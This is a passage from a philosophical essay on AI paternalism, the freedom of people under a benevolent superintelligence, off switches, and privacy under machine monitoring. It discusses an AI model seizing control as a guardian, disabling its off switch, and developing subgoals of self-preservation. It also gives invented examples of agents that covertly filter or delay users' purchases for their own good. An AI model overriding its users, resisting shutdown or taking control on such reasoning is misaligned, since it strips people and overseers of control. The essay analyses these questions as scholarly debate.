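Koralus similarly wants to change what the machine does. He is partly replying to Sunstein, who argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented somehow. A pension scheme, for example, must either enrol employees who never fill in the form or leave them out. Koralus answers that many changes in presentation make little difference to what people choose. Even when presentation does affect choices, he argues, it doesn't follow that somebody should design it to get a particular result. Choices can be presented in a way that nobody designed, just as many old cities have layouts that nobody planned.

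He worries most about whether people can adapt when circumstances change. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary and had little to decide. That was comfortable, but it probably left them less prepared when reforms required them to plan for themselves. Automatic enrolment now puts many people's savings into index funds, which may be a good choice today. If index funds stop being a good choice, people who have never thought about their pension will be slow to notice. A welfare calculation made on the day of enrolment would leave out this risk.

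Koralus therefore proposes AI modelled on Socratic dialogue, which would ask good questions, keep the complexity manageable and leave the judgment to the user. Such a system might ask a buyer who drives a lot how long they plan to keep the car and what they disliked about their last one, instead of marking one car "Best For You". Its choice of questions would still influence the buyer, but the buyer would have to weigh some of the considerations themselves to answer.

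The tutor version in the Turkish school gives this idea some support, since its hints did not lower exam scores the way ready answers did. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, also concludes that AI can help learners regulate their own work if it encourages reflection and is not allowed to supply answers. But students are there to learn, whereas an adult who asks which car to buy may only want a recommendation. If the system replies with questions because the practice will be good for her, it is denying her what she asked for in order to improve her character.

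Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism* describes a similar case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. You refuse to help a friend put up shelves because you think he ought to learn carpentry and don't trust him to learn without a push. Shiffrin counts this as paternalism, even though you haven't forced your friend to do anything. So people can use the argument from practice to justify paternalism as well as to oppose it. Anyone who thinks the car buyer should simply get her answer needs a different argument.

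### Taking over someone's reasoning

Begon also discusses an example from Daniel Groll, where a doctor fears that an unconscious patient will refuse surgery and so operates before he wakes up. If the patient would have agreed, his health and judgment are no worse than if the doctor had waited, but he could still complain that the doctor avoided asking him.

Cholbi (2016) argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that paternalists deny another person equal standing when they put their own judgment in place of that person's because they think it is better. This objection usually disappears if the person consents or the paternalist merely offers reasons. But Cholbi accepts George Tsai's point that offering reasons can still be objectionable when someone piles them up while pressing for a quick decision, leaving the other person no room to think. A watch that lists the risks of wine just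 as its wearer reaches for the bottle might do this, even if every risk is real.

Cholbi thinks some paternalistic acts are worse than others because they interfere with more important powers of reasoning. *Identity Threat* illustrates this with two sisters. Tina wants Ursula to go to Cachet University rather than the less demanding Middling University, and has three ways to make that happen. The last column of the table adds an invented example in which a shopping agent tries to get its user to drink less.

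| Power | What the person uses it for | What Tina does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Seeing an option as worth considering | Throws away Middling's mailings and changes the subject | Filters wine out of every search |
| Discrimination | Choosing among those options | Exaggerates the nightlife near Cachet | Exaggerates the health risks |
| Satisfaction | Carrying out the choice | Posts Ursula's application to Middling too late | Holds back the order until the shop has closed |

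Cholbi considers interference with recognition the worst, because that power determines what a person can care about, and interference with satisfaction the least bad. Whether an act is justified depends on both this ranking and how much good the act does, so a benefit large enough to justify a delayed order might not justify the filter. A conscientious paternalist would interfere with the least central power that would achieve the same good.

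This order differs from that of the six steps from informing to overriding. A locked fridge overrides its owner, but if she had already resolved to stop at one glass, it would interfere only with satisfaction. Cholbi considers quietly filtering out wine more paternalistic, even though it looks gentler and forces nothing on her. He doesn't claim it must be worse overall, because force is a separate wrong. Tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse than lying to her about how it tastes, even though the lie is more paternalistic.

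*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers* challenges Cholbi's ranking with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who gets a blood transfusion against their will, though not to save their life. One hypnotist blocks every thought of transfusions, which interferes with recognition. Another paralyses the patient so that they can't get away, which interferes with satisfaction. Cholbi ranks interference with recognition as worse, but the paralysis seems at least as bad. The ranking is therefore at best a rough guide, since how much the person cares about the choice can matter more than which power someone interferes with.

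The same paper has a more radical objection, which extends the idea of an internality. A young drinker may be a very different person after fifty years of alcoholism, so the harm he does to his later self could resemble harm to somebody else, which Mill would let others prevent. A defender of Cholbi could say that the drinker has authority over all his future selves, but according to the paper, it is unclear which self has that authority. The objection would also justify too much, because choosing a hard career or a risky marriage can leave a later self much worse off too, and few people think that others may therefore interfere.

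### A right to refuse benefits

The philosopher Jonathan Parry thinks paternalism is wrong because it violates a right. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarizes his view that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they have a right to control how others use their bodies or property. Someone who tries to benefit us without adequately consulting our will is treating us as if we lacked that right. In a talk also called *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, Parry (2024) said that once we have rejected a beneficial intervention, others may not justify it by pointing to the benefit.

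Suppose the person who likes long baths tells the sensor company never to call the family about them. The company may still call someone if water is coming through the neighbour's ceiling, because the leak affects the neighbour. It must not call to make the bather safer, even if a call might do that, because the bather has ruled that reason out.

The account allows helping someone who has fainted and can't be asked. It is less clear what counts as consulting someone "adequately", and Kühler's doubts about what health app users have agreed to are relevant here too.

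A person's good may not be enough like their property for Parry's comparison to work. If I take your car, you can't drive it, but if I act for the sake of your health, you still have it. Parry's idea works better as a rule about excuses. Calling a man's relatives about his bath needs an excuse, unlike leaving a bowl of fruit on the table, and he can refuse to let his own benefit serve as that excuse.

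### Whether distrust is an insult

An obvious weakness of the argument from disrespect is that everyone reasons badly sometimes. Begon reports Peter de Marneffe's reply that governments replace citizens' judgment with their own all the time, for instance when they set speed limits, and few drivers feel insulted. Such a rule may imply only that a person is prone to the same errors as everybody else, not that anyone is stupid. Conly's defence of coercion relies on a similar point.

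Cholbi accepts that the evidence against someone's judgment can be sound, but denies that others are always entitled to act on it. As long as a person is minimally competent, he argues, respect requires others to set aside much of what they know about that person's bad decisions, just as a judge has to disregard hearsay. In Begon's account, David Enoch holds nearly the same view: we may believe what the evidence shows about a friend's judgment, but there is something wrong with treating him accordingly.

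Groll's version is stricter and applies especially well to machines. He thinks a doctor who weighs a competent patient's refusal against the medical benefits wrongs the patient, even if the doctor then respects it, because the refusal should have settled the matter. An engine that weighed a user's wish for wine against a health score would treat the user the same way, even when it didn't interfere.

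De Marneffe's reply also suits general rules, such as a speed limit that applies to every driver, better than personal ones. *Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that general laws carry less risk of stigma than interference between individuals, because they discriminate less between people. But a choice engine treats people differently. If it shows "are you sure?" to only some employees when they pick a pension plan, it does so because it has rated them as likely to choose badly, and knowing that everyone makes mistakes is little comfort to them. So the personal detail that makes Sunstein's engines more accurate than a label also makes them more insulting. Keeping the prompt private would prevent the stigma, but the employee would still know what it meant.

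Someone must also decide who falls below the minimum level of competence, and Begon warns that this threshold can reflect existing mistrust of certain groups. An engine that treated everyone over eighty as confused would avoid Cholbi's objection but make a worse mistake.

### Disrespect without a mind

Shiffrin and another philosopher, Jonathan Quong, define paternalism partly by its motive, a low opinion of someone's ability to decide. A smartwatch presumably has no opinion of its wearer, so if disrespect requires such an attitude, a company could stop being disrespectful by automating the decision. That would be strange, because the wearer would still get the same message.

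Cholbi can avoid this by comparing paternalism with cruelty. People are typically cruel knowingly, but they can also be cruel by accident. He thinks people can likewise be paternalistic without meaning to be, and what counts is the mistrust an act shows, whatever the actor feels. The comparison doesn't quite cover machines, because even accidental cruelty is committed by a person. Nobody feels insulted by a lift that won't move when it is overloaded. A fridge that locks based on an estimate of its owner's self-control seems different, but it is hard to say why without mentioning the people who built it.

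Those people often do have that attitude. A designer who wrote the rule that three evenings of wine trigger a warning judged that wearers can't manage their drinking alone. That judgment is about wearers in general, as a legislator's would be, so the designer can also give de Marneffe's reply. *Paternalism at a Distance* allows that superiority or contempt among policy-makers would be a reason for concern, and the same should apply to designers.

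A system that learns is a harder case. Its designers might have set it only to improve wearers' health, and it might have found during training that hiding wine from certain people does so. The designers decided that the system's estimate would count for more than any wearer's own view, even though none of them distrusted this particular wearer and perhaps none of them thought about wine. That decision already involves an attitude towards the wearer's will, even if the designers have no opinion of the wearer's intelligence.

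Parry's account can be applied without looking for an attitude. The philosopher Van Oosterum points out that Enoch and Groll restrict the motives people may act on, whereas Parry restricts the justifications they may give. A watch may have no motives, but the company that sells it still has to justify what the watch does. If a wearer has told the watch to stop sending messages about wine, the company can't defend the next message by saying it was good for her.

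## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would leave people free

A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might be impossible to remove or resist, unlike a smartwatch, which people can take off if they dislike its messages. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people living under a superintelligence would be unfree even if it were benevolent and never interfered with them. Some people would still welcome one.

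### Hopes for a kind guardian

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might take control, and that if we were lucky they might "keep us as pets". Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, reports from a conference in Texas that the thought of AI in charge had at first frightened Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak but now comforted him. He expected the machines to understand that they had to preserve nature, including people, though he thought this was hundreds of years away. According to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he said that people want to be like "the family pet", with someone always looking after them. He had started giving his own dog steak and chicken every night because he wanted to treat others as he hoped to be treated.

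Wozniak has since been more cautious. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, lists him among those who signed its October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The statement, which 9to5Mac reprinted, mentions concerns about "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control".

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, signed it too, although he had recently proposed a benevolent AI guardian himself. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his view that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He said that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called this the wrong way to frame it and asked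 for AI that preserves human dignity and agency (zhangxinyue, 2025).

A baby can control its mother only because she cares about it. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that Hinton questioned whether a similar protective drive would last in an AI system that could rewrite its own code.

### A nanny for two hundred years

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a guardian AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and blocking any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in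 advance, and it would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. It would give up control within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

Goertzel argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do increasing damage with it, and that people will find it harder to keep watch. He thinks nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that stays friendly. Building a mildly superhuman AI nanny would also be very difficult, requiring many research breakthroughs and an effort he compares to the Manhattan Project, but he thought it could be done in a couple of decades. The nanny would give people time to solve the harder problem. He calls the idea odious, but he also finds government odious and still thinks we need government.

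The name "nanny" is a little misleading. Much of the machine's work would be protecting people from each other, such as by stopping a terrorist from releasing an engineered virus, and Mill's harm principle allows this. A nanny also leaves once the children have grown up, whereas Goertzel's machine would hand the world to a more intelligent AI. His later paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a nanny that holds off vastly superhuman AI forever.

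According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If so, the nanny would give people little extra time. Goertzel also considers the worry that the nanny's builders might secretly program it to obey only them. He answers that this would be dangerous for them, since others might torture them for the password, and that an open, democratic project would make it less likely. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw after the nanny had taken over, when nobody could undo it.

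### More freedom than governments allow

The question also came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, in a discussion called *Does the idea of AGI that benevolently control us appeal to EA* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Only a handful of people replied, so it is a poor guide to what most effective altruists think, but one reply contains the best argument for a guardian. The commenter argued that if a benevolent AI found that freedom was one of people's highest values, it would try to improve the world while giving them as much freedom as possible. The commenter thought it was "not a particularly high bar" for an AI to allow more freedom than a typical government does.

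A government sets one speed limit for everybody because it can't predict which drivers will crash. A superintelligence that could stop a car a second before an accident wouldn't need the limit. It could also protect people from gangs, violent partners and corrupt officials, who now take away much of their freedom.

Other commenters attached conditions or had doubts. One liked the idea of "caring recommendations" that people could always opt out of, which is closer to advice than to control. Another said benevolent control seemed good by definition, which is true but doesn't help anyone recognise it. The most troubling reply pointed out that a machine with real control over people could decide what they should want, make them want it, and then give it to them. Counting their options wouldn't reveal that anything was wrong.

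### Freedom as having no master

In the argument about governments, people are freer the more they can do without interference. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks freedom also depends on whether anyone has the power to interfere. He describes a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, he argues, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Pettit's theory revives an old republican idea that freedom means having no master, so even a master who allows people a lot of latitude makes them unfree.

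Pettit calls the rider's power domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make, even if it never does. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's 1997 explanation that power is arbitrary when the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves judge them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes a later version in which interference counts as arbitrary if the person affected doesn't control it. If an AI's design forced it to serve people's interests as they saw them, its power might not be arbitrary in the earlier sense, but it would be in the later one unless people could also control it.

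Pettit doesn't object to all interference. He thinks citizens can be free under laws if they can effectively contest what their government decides. The same test applies to smaller powers, such as a company that can lock its customers' fridges remotely but never has. On Pettit's account, the customers' freedom depends on whether they could stop the company, for instance by disabling the lock or going to court, or would have to hope that it left them alone. If only actual interference mattered, they would have lost no freedom.

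Bales acknowledges in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that some people think unused power takes nothing away from anyone. Bales also points out that power over others can be legitimate. A basketball coach doesn't disempower players by deciding how they train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. But unlike players, who can usually leave their team, people could not leave a world that a superintelligence controlled.

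Pettit's everyday check for domination is the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without having to bow and scrape. Sparrow thinks everyone would fail it with a superintelligence, even a friendly one. People would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He says many women and employees already know what it is like when somebody can make trouble for them on a whim.

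The eyeball test assumes that people can usually tell when they are under someone's power. They may be able to tell with a bad boss. But Wozniak found the thought of machine rule comforting, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at putting people at ease. People could then feel like its equals while remaining entirely in its power, so their acceptance would be weak evidence that they were free.

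### Why friendliness is not enough for Sparrow

Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered steps, which can be shortened to these:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free if something has the power to interfere in their choices and they cannot control that power.
3. A friendly superintelligence would have such a power over people.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

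Sparrow concludes that if AI research might really lead to superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt that research. He considers work on making the machine friendly a distraction.

Sparrow argues that premise 3 holds even for a friendly machine, which would interfere only when this was good for people, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He says people's freedom has to be robust, and it isn't if it would disappear as soon as a more powerful party changed its mind.

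A friendly machine might instead ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, an idea that Sparrow connects with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It would work like the executive branch of a government, leaving the decisions to people. Sparrow sees some merit in this and agrees that AI can help us reach our own goals. But he thinks a government must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to stop it if it fails to convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult people only as long as it chose to.

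Sparrow argues that a superintelligence that merely never wants to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. He accepts that people would keep their freedom if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against their interests. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether something with such fixed desires would be a real agent. Fixing its goals would also make any error in them permanent, so its idea of what was good for people might move further and further from their own.

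In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands," robots have to serve people and guard them from harm, so they take over every activity that could hurt anyone and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor had protected the system against human tampering. When he sees what it has done, he tries to destroy it and fails.

### If the argument applied to God

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, objects that if Sparrow's argument is sound, a matching argument shows that people should not want God to exist, because God could also interfere in their choices and they could not control him. Anyone who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe he does, must therefore reject one of the premises.

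Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's account of God, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good, because such a being would always know what was best and do it. This God might never have intervened in the world. Luck doesn't use the God of any particular religion, because the God who let Job's children die clearly had arbitrary power over people. The table shows how Luck applies Sparrow's points.

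| What might protect freedom | Sparrow on a superintelligence | Luck on God |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness | It would still be a dictator | People could not control even perfectly good interference |
| Consultation | Nobody could overthrow it | Nobody could remove God from power |
| Being unable to want wrong | It might not be a real agent | God cannot want wrong either, yet few people deny that God is an agent |
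| Equality | People could not look it in the eye | People are even less God's equals |

Luck's answer about agency is a good one even if God is left out of it. Most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, and we still consider them agents.

His argument about kindness may be too quick, though. A believer could say that a God who by nature always does what is best never acts on a whim. On Pettit's earlier account of arbitrary power, that might make premise 3 false for God while leaving it true for a machine. But this reply only partly succeeds, because the earlier account also requires power to follow people's interests as they themselves judge them, and God might know those interests better than they do.

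Luck himself thinks the believer should reject premise 1, and he compares two possible futures to show why. In both, a superintelligence helps people invent life-changing technologies, and they become so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second machine is clearly better, even though it dominates humanity.

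Luck therefore proposes that people should want to be "optimally free", with as much freedom as possible but with something able to interfere when that is right. The loss of freedom is still a downside. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns the child with a cigarette.

Parenting also gives him an example of domination that most people accept. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing parents' arbitrary power over their children would sacrifice things that matter more, including good care and intimacy. She thinks children should have the least dominating upbringing compatible with these. Similarly, Luck would find it suspect to wish that a wise and benevolent alien civilisation didn't exist, if it would interfere with us only when that was right.

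### A god that people build

Luck's two futures are convincing partly because the machine in the story is guaranteed to be right. An equally powerful machine that had misjudged the aliens might stop humanity from defending itself. God's goodness follows from Swinburne's definition, but a machine's goodness would depend on whether its builders had succeeded. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton as saying of present systems that "their main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal people give them. Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, so his conclusion applies only if it were.

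Believers also don't have to worry about who is behind God, but people would have reason to worry about who made a superintelligence. Whoever chose its goals would gain power over everyone else through it, even without the secret override that Goertzel discusses.

Wanting something to exist is also different from building it. A company that built a superintelligence would put everyone under the superintelligence's power, including people who objected and people not yet born, whereas a person who hopes there is a God doesn't put anyone under God's power. Someone could consistently hope that a kind alien civilisation exists and still deny that a company has the right to build something like it.

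Neither future involves paternalism, which is the biggest gap for this debate. When the machine stops the attack, it protects aliens from people, which Mill would allow. The cigarette case also involves a victim. Only the parenting example supports overruling people for their own good, and Luck explicitly declines to argue that adults are like children. So a reader could accept everything he says about optimal freedom and still think that a superintelligence has no right to hide the wine. Pettit would go further. He considers it a clear example of domination when someone interferes with you based on their view of your interests instead of your own.

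Luck's argument undermines the idea that a loss of freedom is enough to settle whether to build a superintelligence. He compares building one to boarding a plane. If the best possible outcome was a hijacking that everyone survived, you would refuse to board whatever the odds. But as he notes, this assumes that the alternatives aren't worse. Goertzel thinks they could be, as do effective altruists who expect an AI catastrophe and would settle for a controlling machine instead. Sparrow himself allows that people might in some circumstances have to agree to become AI's pets, provided they see this as a threat and not a promise.

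### Whether an off switch would settle it

Sparrow and Luck disagree about premise 1. Sparrow thinks people should want to be free of every power they can't control, while Luck thinks they should object only to powers that dominate them wrongly. If people could switch the AI off or replace it, that would affect premise 3 instead, because they would control its power. The AI would then be more like a government that its citizens can remove.

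The switch would have to work even if the machine had a reason to disable it. According to Rogelberg, Hinton expects any smart AI to very quickly develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. If a superintelligence could disable the switch but left it alone out of kindness, people would be like the horse whose rider lets it wander. If it couldn't disable the switch, it would be weaker than the machine Sparrow has in mind, which could defeat any human attempt to limit it. Bales suggests that AI systems might create institutions that limit one another's power over people. This could protect people from any single machine, but people would still depend on the machines to maintain the institutions.

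Somebody would also have to control the off switch. A company or a president who controlled it alone would have much of the machine's power over everyone else. A public vote on whether to turn the machine off would be fairer, but it wouldn't let an individual opt out the way deleting an app does. The voters might also depend on the machine for information about its performance, and if it had shaped what they wanted, they would never want to turn it off.

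Sparrow and Luck would still disagree if the switch had none of these problems. In Luck's second future, the decadent humans would turn the machine off before it could save the aliens. Sparrow could accept that risk as part of being free, but Luck would have a reason to build the machine without a switch. That reason would be good only if, before building the machine, people had strong grounds for trusting its judgment over their own, because they could not reverse the decision afterwards.

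## The case against being watched, even by a kind observer

Pettit's horse is unfree because of what its rider could do. A related objection applies to an observer who only watches. Suppose the bathroom sensors timed every bath but never raised an alarm, and the smartwatch counted glasses of wine but never sent a message. Most of the arguments about paternalism wouldn't apply, because nobody would have interfered with the bather or the drinker, but many people would still object.

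### What watching takes away

People who are watched lose some control over what others know about them. Someone may joke with a friend about how much wine they drink but keep it from a doctor. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, draw on Helen Nissenbaum's idea that sharing information can be acceptable in one context and violate someone's privacy in another. On this view, a company that records when people bathe can wrong them even if they never find out, just as someone who secretly reads a diary wrongs the diarist.

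Being watched also changes behaviour. The ACLU of Texas, a civil liberties group, suggests that some drivers may worry that roadside signs showing their speed are also identifying and reporting them. Other road users benefit if those drivers slow down, but nobody benefits if people cut short a harmless bath or decide not to look up an embarrassing symptom because they feel watched.

Mill's argument that people learn to judge by choosing also supports privacy, because learners need somewhere to try things and fail. Some people use chatbots for this. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University collected written answers in which one user discusses "Things I haven't decided about that I am just exploring" and another sings to AI apps but would never sing to a person. They might well stop if they thought even a friendly person was listening.

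Finally, records can outlast the kind observer. The watch company might go bankrupt and sell its data, or a court might order it to hand over a customer's drinking history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* lists "function creep" as a concern, where people gradually find new uses for information collected for another purpose. Deletion helps, but participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues doubted that it would remove everything a company had inferred from their conversations.

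Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid some of these losses, since the singer would go on singing. But people would have even less control over what others knew about them, and the records would be just as dangerous. Monitoring also has benefits to weigh against the losses. For example, someone who lives alone and is afraid of falling may take longer baths because the sensors make them feel safer.

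### Posner and the computer that isn't sentient

In December 2005, after news broke of the National Security Agency's domestic surveillance, the American judge Richard Posner defended using computers to sift private communications for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. Outside the Beltway's *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* quotes his claim that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy." Posner argued that a computer is not a sentient being, and that this sifting keeps intelligence officers from reading most private data. In a passage that Young (2006) quotes, he accepted that legal limits would apply once an officer wanted to examine a conversation the program had picked out.

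His view has some intuitive appeal, since most people would rather have a motion sensor in the bathroom than a nurse. But TeachPrivacy, a privacy blog, objects that on this view a government could collect everything about everyone without invading anybody's privacy, as long as computers did the collecting. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Surveillance by Algorithm*, also argues that monitoring matters even before a person sees the data. He points to leaked documents showing that the British intelligence agency GCHQ had collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users.

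In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that when an artificial agent has access to someone's data, what matters is what the agent is able and empowered to do, not whether a human also had access. A sensor that turns on the bathroom fan and stores nothing can do very little with the fact that someone is there. If the same sensor feeds a system that records every visit and can phone the family, the person's position is quite different, although neither system is conscious.

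Posner could reply that the invasion happens only when the family gets the call. But the system's owner can already expose the bather, who has to rely on the owner not to. This dependence resembles Pettit's point about the rider. It also explains why a scan that leaves no record and can't lead to any action seems fairly harmless, and Posner's critics can accept that.

Privacy law can also apply when no human reads the data. Chopra (2012) notes in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations* that European privacy law applies to the mere processing of personal data. Kerr (2019) likewise challenges, in *Schrödinger's Robot*, what he calls the received view that robots and AIs don't matter to privacy law because they lack sentience and human-level cognition.

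### Machines that understand, remember and report

Posner was writing about programs that searched for names and numbers. Even one of his critics, in Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself* (2005), granted that computers "can't really do anything by themselves". That concession is out of date now that personal agents can send emails and make purchases.

A system that can interpret ordinary language can work out things its user never stated. Kwesi and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred personal attributes from seemingly innocuous text with up to 85% accuracy. The ACLU argues that eavesdropping invades privacy whether or not the eavesdropper is intelligent, but that intelligence affects the quality of the information it flags or keeps. A keyword search might miss the drinker's problem, but a chatbot could infer it from complaints about sleep, a row with a partner and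 a question about liver tests.

Memory makes this more serious, because remarks that are harmless separately can form a revealing history. If the system can also report conversations, a person may read them, a possibility Posner left out. Protective monitoring exists partly to bring certain conversations to a person's attention, so by Posner's standard it raises a privacy problem for everyone it flags, including people it flags by mistake. Users can't know in advance whether they will be flagged.

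How a machine presents itself may also matter. Ryan Calo's *Peeping HALs* draws on research suggesting that people react to computers and robots as they do to other people, especially when the machines have eyes or expressive faces, or use natural language. If so, a talking watch could make its wearer self-conscious even if it stored nothing. Posner could still deny that this invades privacy, but it might change the wearer's behaviour.

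### Wikipedia after the 2013 disclosures

The best-known evidence that people hold back when watched comes from a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney. In June 2013, newspapers began reporting Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. Penney expected the reports to discourage people from reading about subjects that might make them look suspicious.

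He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Together they had more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. He compared the level and trend of monthly views before and after June 2013, a method called an interrupted time series. Monthly views immediately fell by about 995,000, or over 30% of the May total.

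The article on Hamas complicated the result because its readership soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the immediate drop in views was just under 25%, and the monthly trend went from a rise of about 41,000 views to a fall of about 26,000. With it included, the trend showed no statistically significant change. Excluding the article is reasonable, but the evidence for a lasting effect depends on doing so.

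Penney also checked whether people were simply reading Wikipedia less. The table compares the 30 terrorism articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with other groups of articles.

| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Change in the later trend |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, most sensitive | 25% fall | From rising to falling |
| Domestic security agencies | 7% fall, not significant | Not significant |
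| Infrastructure | 2% fall, not significant | Not significant |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% fall | Not significant |

The general dip could account for 15 points of the fall in terrorism reading, leaving about 10. The contrast with the security articles is also less certain than it looks in the table. The fall for those articles was about 19% before Penney corrected for similarities between neighbouring months, though it wasn't significant then either.

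The study had no true control group, since the news could reach anyone. The articles weren't a random sample, and page views don't show how many people stayed away. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 might also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some of the drop could reflect fading interest. Comparing the articles with ones about bridges and ports wouldn't rule out that explanation.

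Penney asked 415 people online how likely they would be to avoid each of a set of topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average was 2.62, which is higher than their ratings for other privacy concerns but below the midpoint of 3.

Other researchers found smaller or shorter effects. Marthews and Tucker found a 5% drop in Google searches for sensitive terms. Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of a privacy browser, and found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly". In an experiment, Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing publicity made people behave more cautiously.

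These findings are decent evidence that news of surveillance made some people hold back for a while, and weaker evidence that they continued to. They are less informative about a kind observer, because someone reading about dirty bombs might fear being mistaken for a terrorist, while a smartwatch wearer has no such worry. But Penney doubts that fear of prosecution explains the whole drop, because there was little evidence of anyone being punished for reading Wikipedia. Embarrassment or fear of being labelled could have the same effect, and a friendly health app could cause both.

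### Why people confide in chatbots

Many people tell chatbots more than they tell anyone else, so observation doesn't always make people hold back. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults, conducted from 18 to 22 May 2026 with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points. All of them had used AI for a social or emotional purpose in the previous six months, as had 27% of adult internet users. This definition included people who had only used AI to amuse themselves.

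Of these users, 39% had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people, and 73% said they were open and honest with it. Only 17% often or sometimes felt judged afterwards. But just 31% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust that their conversations were private and confidential. Many users were therefore open with AI without strongly trusting the company to keep their conversations private.

The written answers suggest why. Users mostly wanted to keep things from particular people, such as a husband or a boss. One didn't want their landlord to find out about wipes flushed down the toilet. One person with bipolar II disorder told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but not their therapist, because they feared he would force them into hospital. Another described AI as somewhere to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Some users refused to answer, and one asked why they would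 tell a survey what they didn't tell other people. Answering was optional and the center published only a selection of the answers, so they don't show how common these motives are.

Users' fear that someone will act on what they say matters at least as much here as their fear of being judged. A company could monitor a chatbot without making it sound more judgmental, but it couldn't phone a user's family and still promise that talking to the chatbot would have no consequences. Checks within the conversation may be easier to accept. One user said the AI always asks whether they feel like acting on their darker thoughts but still gives them space to talk.

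Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, found similar motives in a survey of 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI, which 62.4% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry someone else. About a fifth were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them cares for her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, and nobody would be there to watch him if she went into hospital. An alert to her family would cause the worry that people like her are trying to avoid.

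Feeling understood also encourages people to talk. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users. Almost all thought a chatbot's empathy was only a programmed imitation, but almost all said they shared more when they perceived it. One felt less embarrassed because the listener was a computer program, but another didn't want to discuss trauma with something that seemed robotic.

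Most of the 21 people interviewed took no steps to protect their privacy when talking to the chatbots. A few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their information, which doesn't follow. The interviews took place between June and August 2025, and the researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, so the results may not apply to other users. The interviews do show how a chatbot can draw secrets out of people without convincing them that it really cares.

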